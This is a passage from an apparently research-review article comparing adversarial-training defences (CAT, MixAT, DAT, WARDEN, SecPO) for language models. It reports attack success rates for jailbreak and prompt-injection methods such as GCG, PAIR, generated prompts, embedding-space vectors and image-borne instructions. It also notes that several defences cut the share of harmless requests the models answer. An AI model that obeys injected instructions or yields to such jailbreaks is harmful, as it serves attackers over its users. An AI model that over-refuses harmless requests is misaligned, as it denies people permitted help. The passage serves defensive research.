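Fu and Wang used the bound to derive a new training method, which adds a penalty that keeps the singular values close to each other. On Vicuna-7B, the win rate was 65.1 per cent with the penalty and 36.7 without it, but PAIR also succeeded more often, at 16.0 against 7.8 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate was lower with the penalty, at 29.7 against 45.7 per cent. They also weighted the safety part of the loss at 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it, so the lower weight may explain Vicuna's better answers. The experiment therefore supports the theory only weakly.

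The transfer may have another cause, which none of these studies tests directly. CAT lowers the probability of harmful answers, and GCG searches for a suffix that makes such an answer likely. If the answer has become very unlikely near many harmful prompts, it may have become unlikely whichever input the attacker uses.

### Prompts that training doesn't cover

Perturbing a request's vectors produces only points near the original, but a reworded request can lie far from it. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues published in 2025, therefore trains on altered text as well as perturbed embeddings. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, the average attack success rate was 1.3 per cent for the public MixAT model and 5.0 per cent for the public CAT model. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT did worse, with a rate of 3.1 per cent compared with 1.3 per cent for CAT.

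Both methods are vulnerable to a different kind of attack. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that continuous training searches thoroughly around each training prompt but uses too few prompts to cover natural language. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. Given a harmful answer, the model can generate many different prompts that might lead to that answer.

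For their own method, DAT, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in the training data, kept the 16 most effective, and ran CAT on the result. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B for 100 other harmful behaviours. "Any attack" counts a behaviour if at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

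| Training | GCG | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT stopped every attack based on random variations of a request, but generated prompts still succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Training on generated prompts alone protected better against generated prompts than against random variations. Training on perturbed vectors seems to protect against altered versions of known requests, while training on new text seems to protect against new ways of asking. However, even a misspelling can change the tokens and so move the input outside the ball. Enlarging the ball is evidently not enough, because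 this version of CAT had no radius and limited the perturbation only by the number of steps.

CAT also left the model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU almost unchanged, at 63.7 per cent compared with 63.8, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell by nearly 20 points. Xhonneux and colleagues had warned about this kind of hidden damage.

The 32 per cent for DAT probably makes it look better than it is, because the same technique generated both its training prompts and the test attack. The number of training prompts mattered less than their quality. At equal willingness to answer harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour made the model resist 78 per cent of generated attacks, compared with 39 per cent for the 16 least effective and 46 per cent for a single effective prompt.

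Zhang and colleagues kept the same prompts and changed how much each one counts. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss with

τ · log( average of exp(loss / τ) )

and adapts τ during training. Suppose four prompts have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. An ordinary average gives each a quarter of the influence on the update. With τ = 1, the prompt with a loss of 5 gets about 95 per cent.

WARDEN helped most where the original method had left the model vulnerable. On Mistral-7B, one version cut the average attack success rate from 44.1 per cent with CAPO to 20.6 per cent, with almost no loss of usefulness. On Zephyr-7B it cut the rate from 22.6 to 12.1 per cent, but the score on simple harmless queries fell from 97.5 to 47.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard prompts doesn't guarantee protection from very different attacks, and they didn't test generated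 prompts of the kind that defeated CAT.

### A negative result on prompt injection

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried training on perturbed vectors for a different problem, prompt injection, but abandoned the approach. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model reads for an honest user. The model should ignore the hidden instruction and still do the user's task.

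The researchers inserted ten adjustable vectors into each injected text, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". They adjusted these vectors for five or ten steps to make the model obey the injection, then trained the model to prefer the right answer. They tried three positions for the vectors with each step count, making six configurations, and compared these with training on fixed text attacks. All the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

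| Attack during training | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Vectors in random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Vectors in random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
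| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

All six configurations blocked most attacks, but none did better than fixed text, and the most secure ones made the model much less capable. Chen and colleagues therefore trained on text. They added that real attackers in their setting supply text, not embeddings.

The loss of capability is a solid finding, and it agrees with Fu and Wang's win rates. The security comparison is much weaker because it used six fixed attack templates, close to the ones in the baseline's training data. The same baseline failed between 84.6 and 95.1 per cent of the time against attacks that adapt to the model.

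Another result from Chen and colleagues shows that the fixed templates can mislead. They trained a model with the same loss as the baseline, but on text attacks that a search program had optimised against it. On the fixed templates, its attack success rate was 2.3 per cent, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.8 per cent. Under an adaptive genetic search, its rate was 29.2 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for the baseline. On the fixed templates alone, this model would also have looked like a failure. Chen and colleagues give no adaptive results for the six vector configurations, so their real ranking is unknown.

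Several other differences could explain why CAT and CAPO did well and this experiment did not. This experiment's task is harder in one respect, because the right response to an injected document depends on what the user asked for, whereas the same refusal fits every harmful request.

CAT also moves every token of the prompt a little, whereas Chen and colleagues adjusted only the ten vectors they added. Chen and colleagues' optimiser moves each coordinate by roughly 0.0005 per step, or about 0.005 in ten steps. If the embeddings are about as long as those of the related Llama model in the rounding experiments, ten steps move each added vector about a quarter of an embedding's length, and it would probably still round to its starting word.

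The loss may matter more. Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the trained model with the original one. In their setting, the original model receives the injected text and follows the injection, so staying close to it hinders the defence. CAPO gives its reference model the clean prompt instead. Chen and colleagues made the same change in their own loss, SecPO, and with text attacks it reduced adaptive success rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. They report no run that combines this loss with perturbed vectors, which would be the fairest comparison with CAPO.

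The base model is a less likely cause, because CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 11.2 to 3.4 per cent in Fu and Wang's experiments.

Chen and colleagues also weaken the argument that searching for text attacks takes too much computation. Their program tries up to 240 injections per training example, but it runs many searches in parallel, and training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors. Fu and Wang's CAT run on a model of that size took about 15 minutes. The text search takes far more computation, but developers can reuse the attacks it finds for other models. Text training with the SecPO loss reduced the success rates of three adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to between 7.0 and 12.3 per cent.

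### Attackers who can supply vectors

The objection that nobody can type these vectors applies to a hosted chatbot but not to an openly released model, because anyone with the weights can supply vectors directly. Xhonneux and colleagues note that researchers have already defeated safety training with attacks in embedding space.

When an attacker controls the vectors, success rates in embedding space directly measure the danger, and text-only tests understate it. Embedding-space tests shouldn't limit the size of the perturbation, however, because the attacker has no reason to keep the vectors within 0.05 of an embedding's length. Even perfect resistance to perturbed vectors wouldn't secure an open model, because anyone with the weights can also retrain it.

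People who don't have a model's weights can still give it off-vocabulary vectors if it accepts images. An encoder turns the picture into continuous vectors, which the language model processes together with its word embeddings. Whoever uploads the picture controls these vectors indirectly, within the limits of what the encoder can produce from valid pixels, so the appropriate test is an attack on the pixels. Training on text attacks may help against some image attacks. Chen and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on text attacks only, then tried to control it with instructions written on images. None of these attacks succeeded, whereas 77 to 100 per cent succeeded against the undefended model and the baseline. But the images contained readable words, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to subtle changes in pixels.

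A defense against attackers who can only type needs different tests. GCG requires gradients, so it represents an attacker who has the target's weights, or one who develops an attack on an open model and hopes it also works on a hosted one. Hu and colleagues found that their generated prompts transferred to other models much better than GCG's strings did. PAIR and genetic searches need only the model's replies, which any user of a hosted chatbot can see. Fixed templates represent an attacker who never adapts. Perturbed vectors can still be a way to train a hosted chatbot with little compute, but only adaptive text attacks can show whether the training worked.
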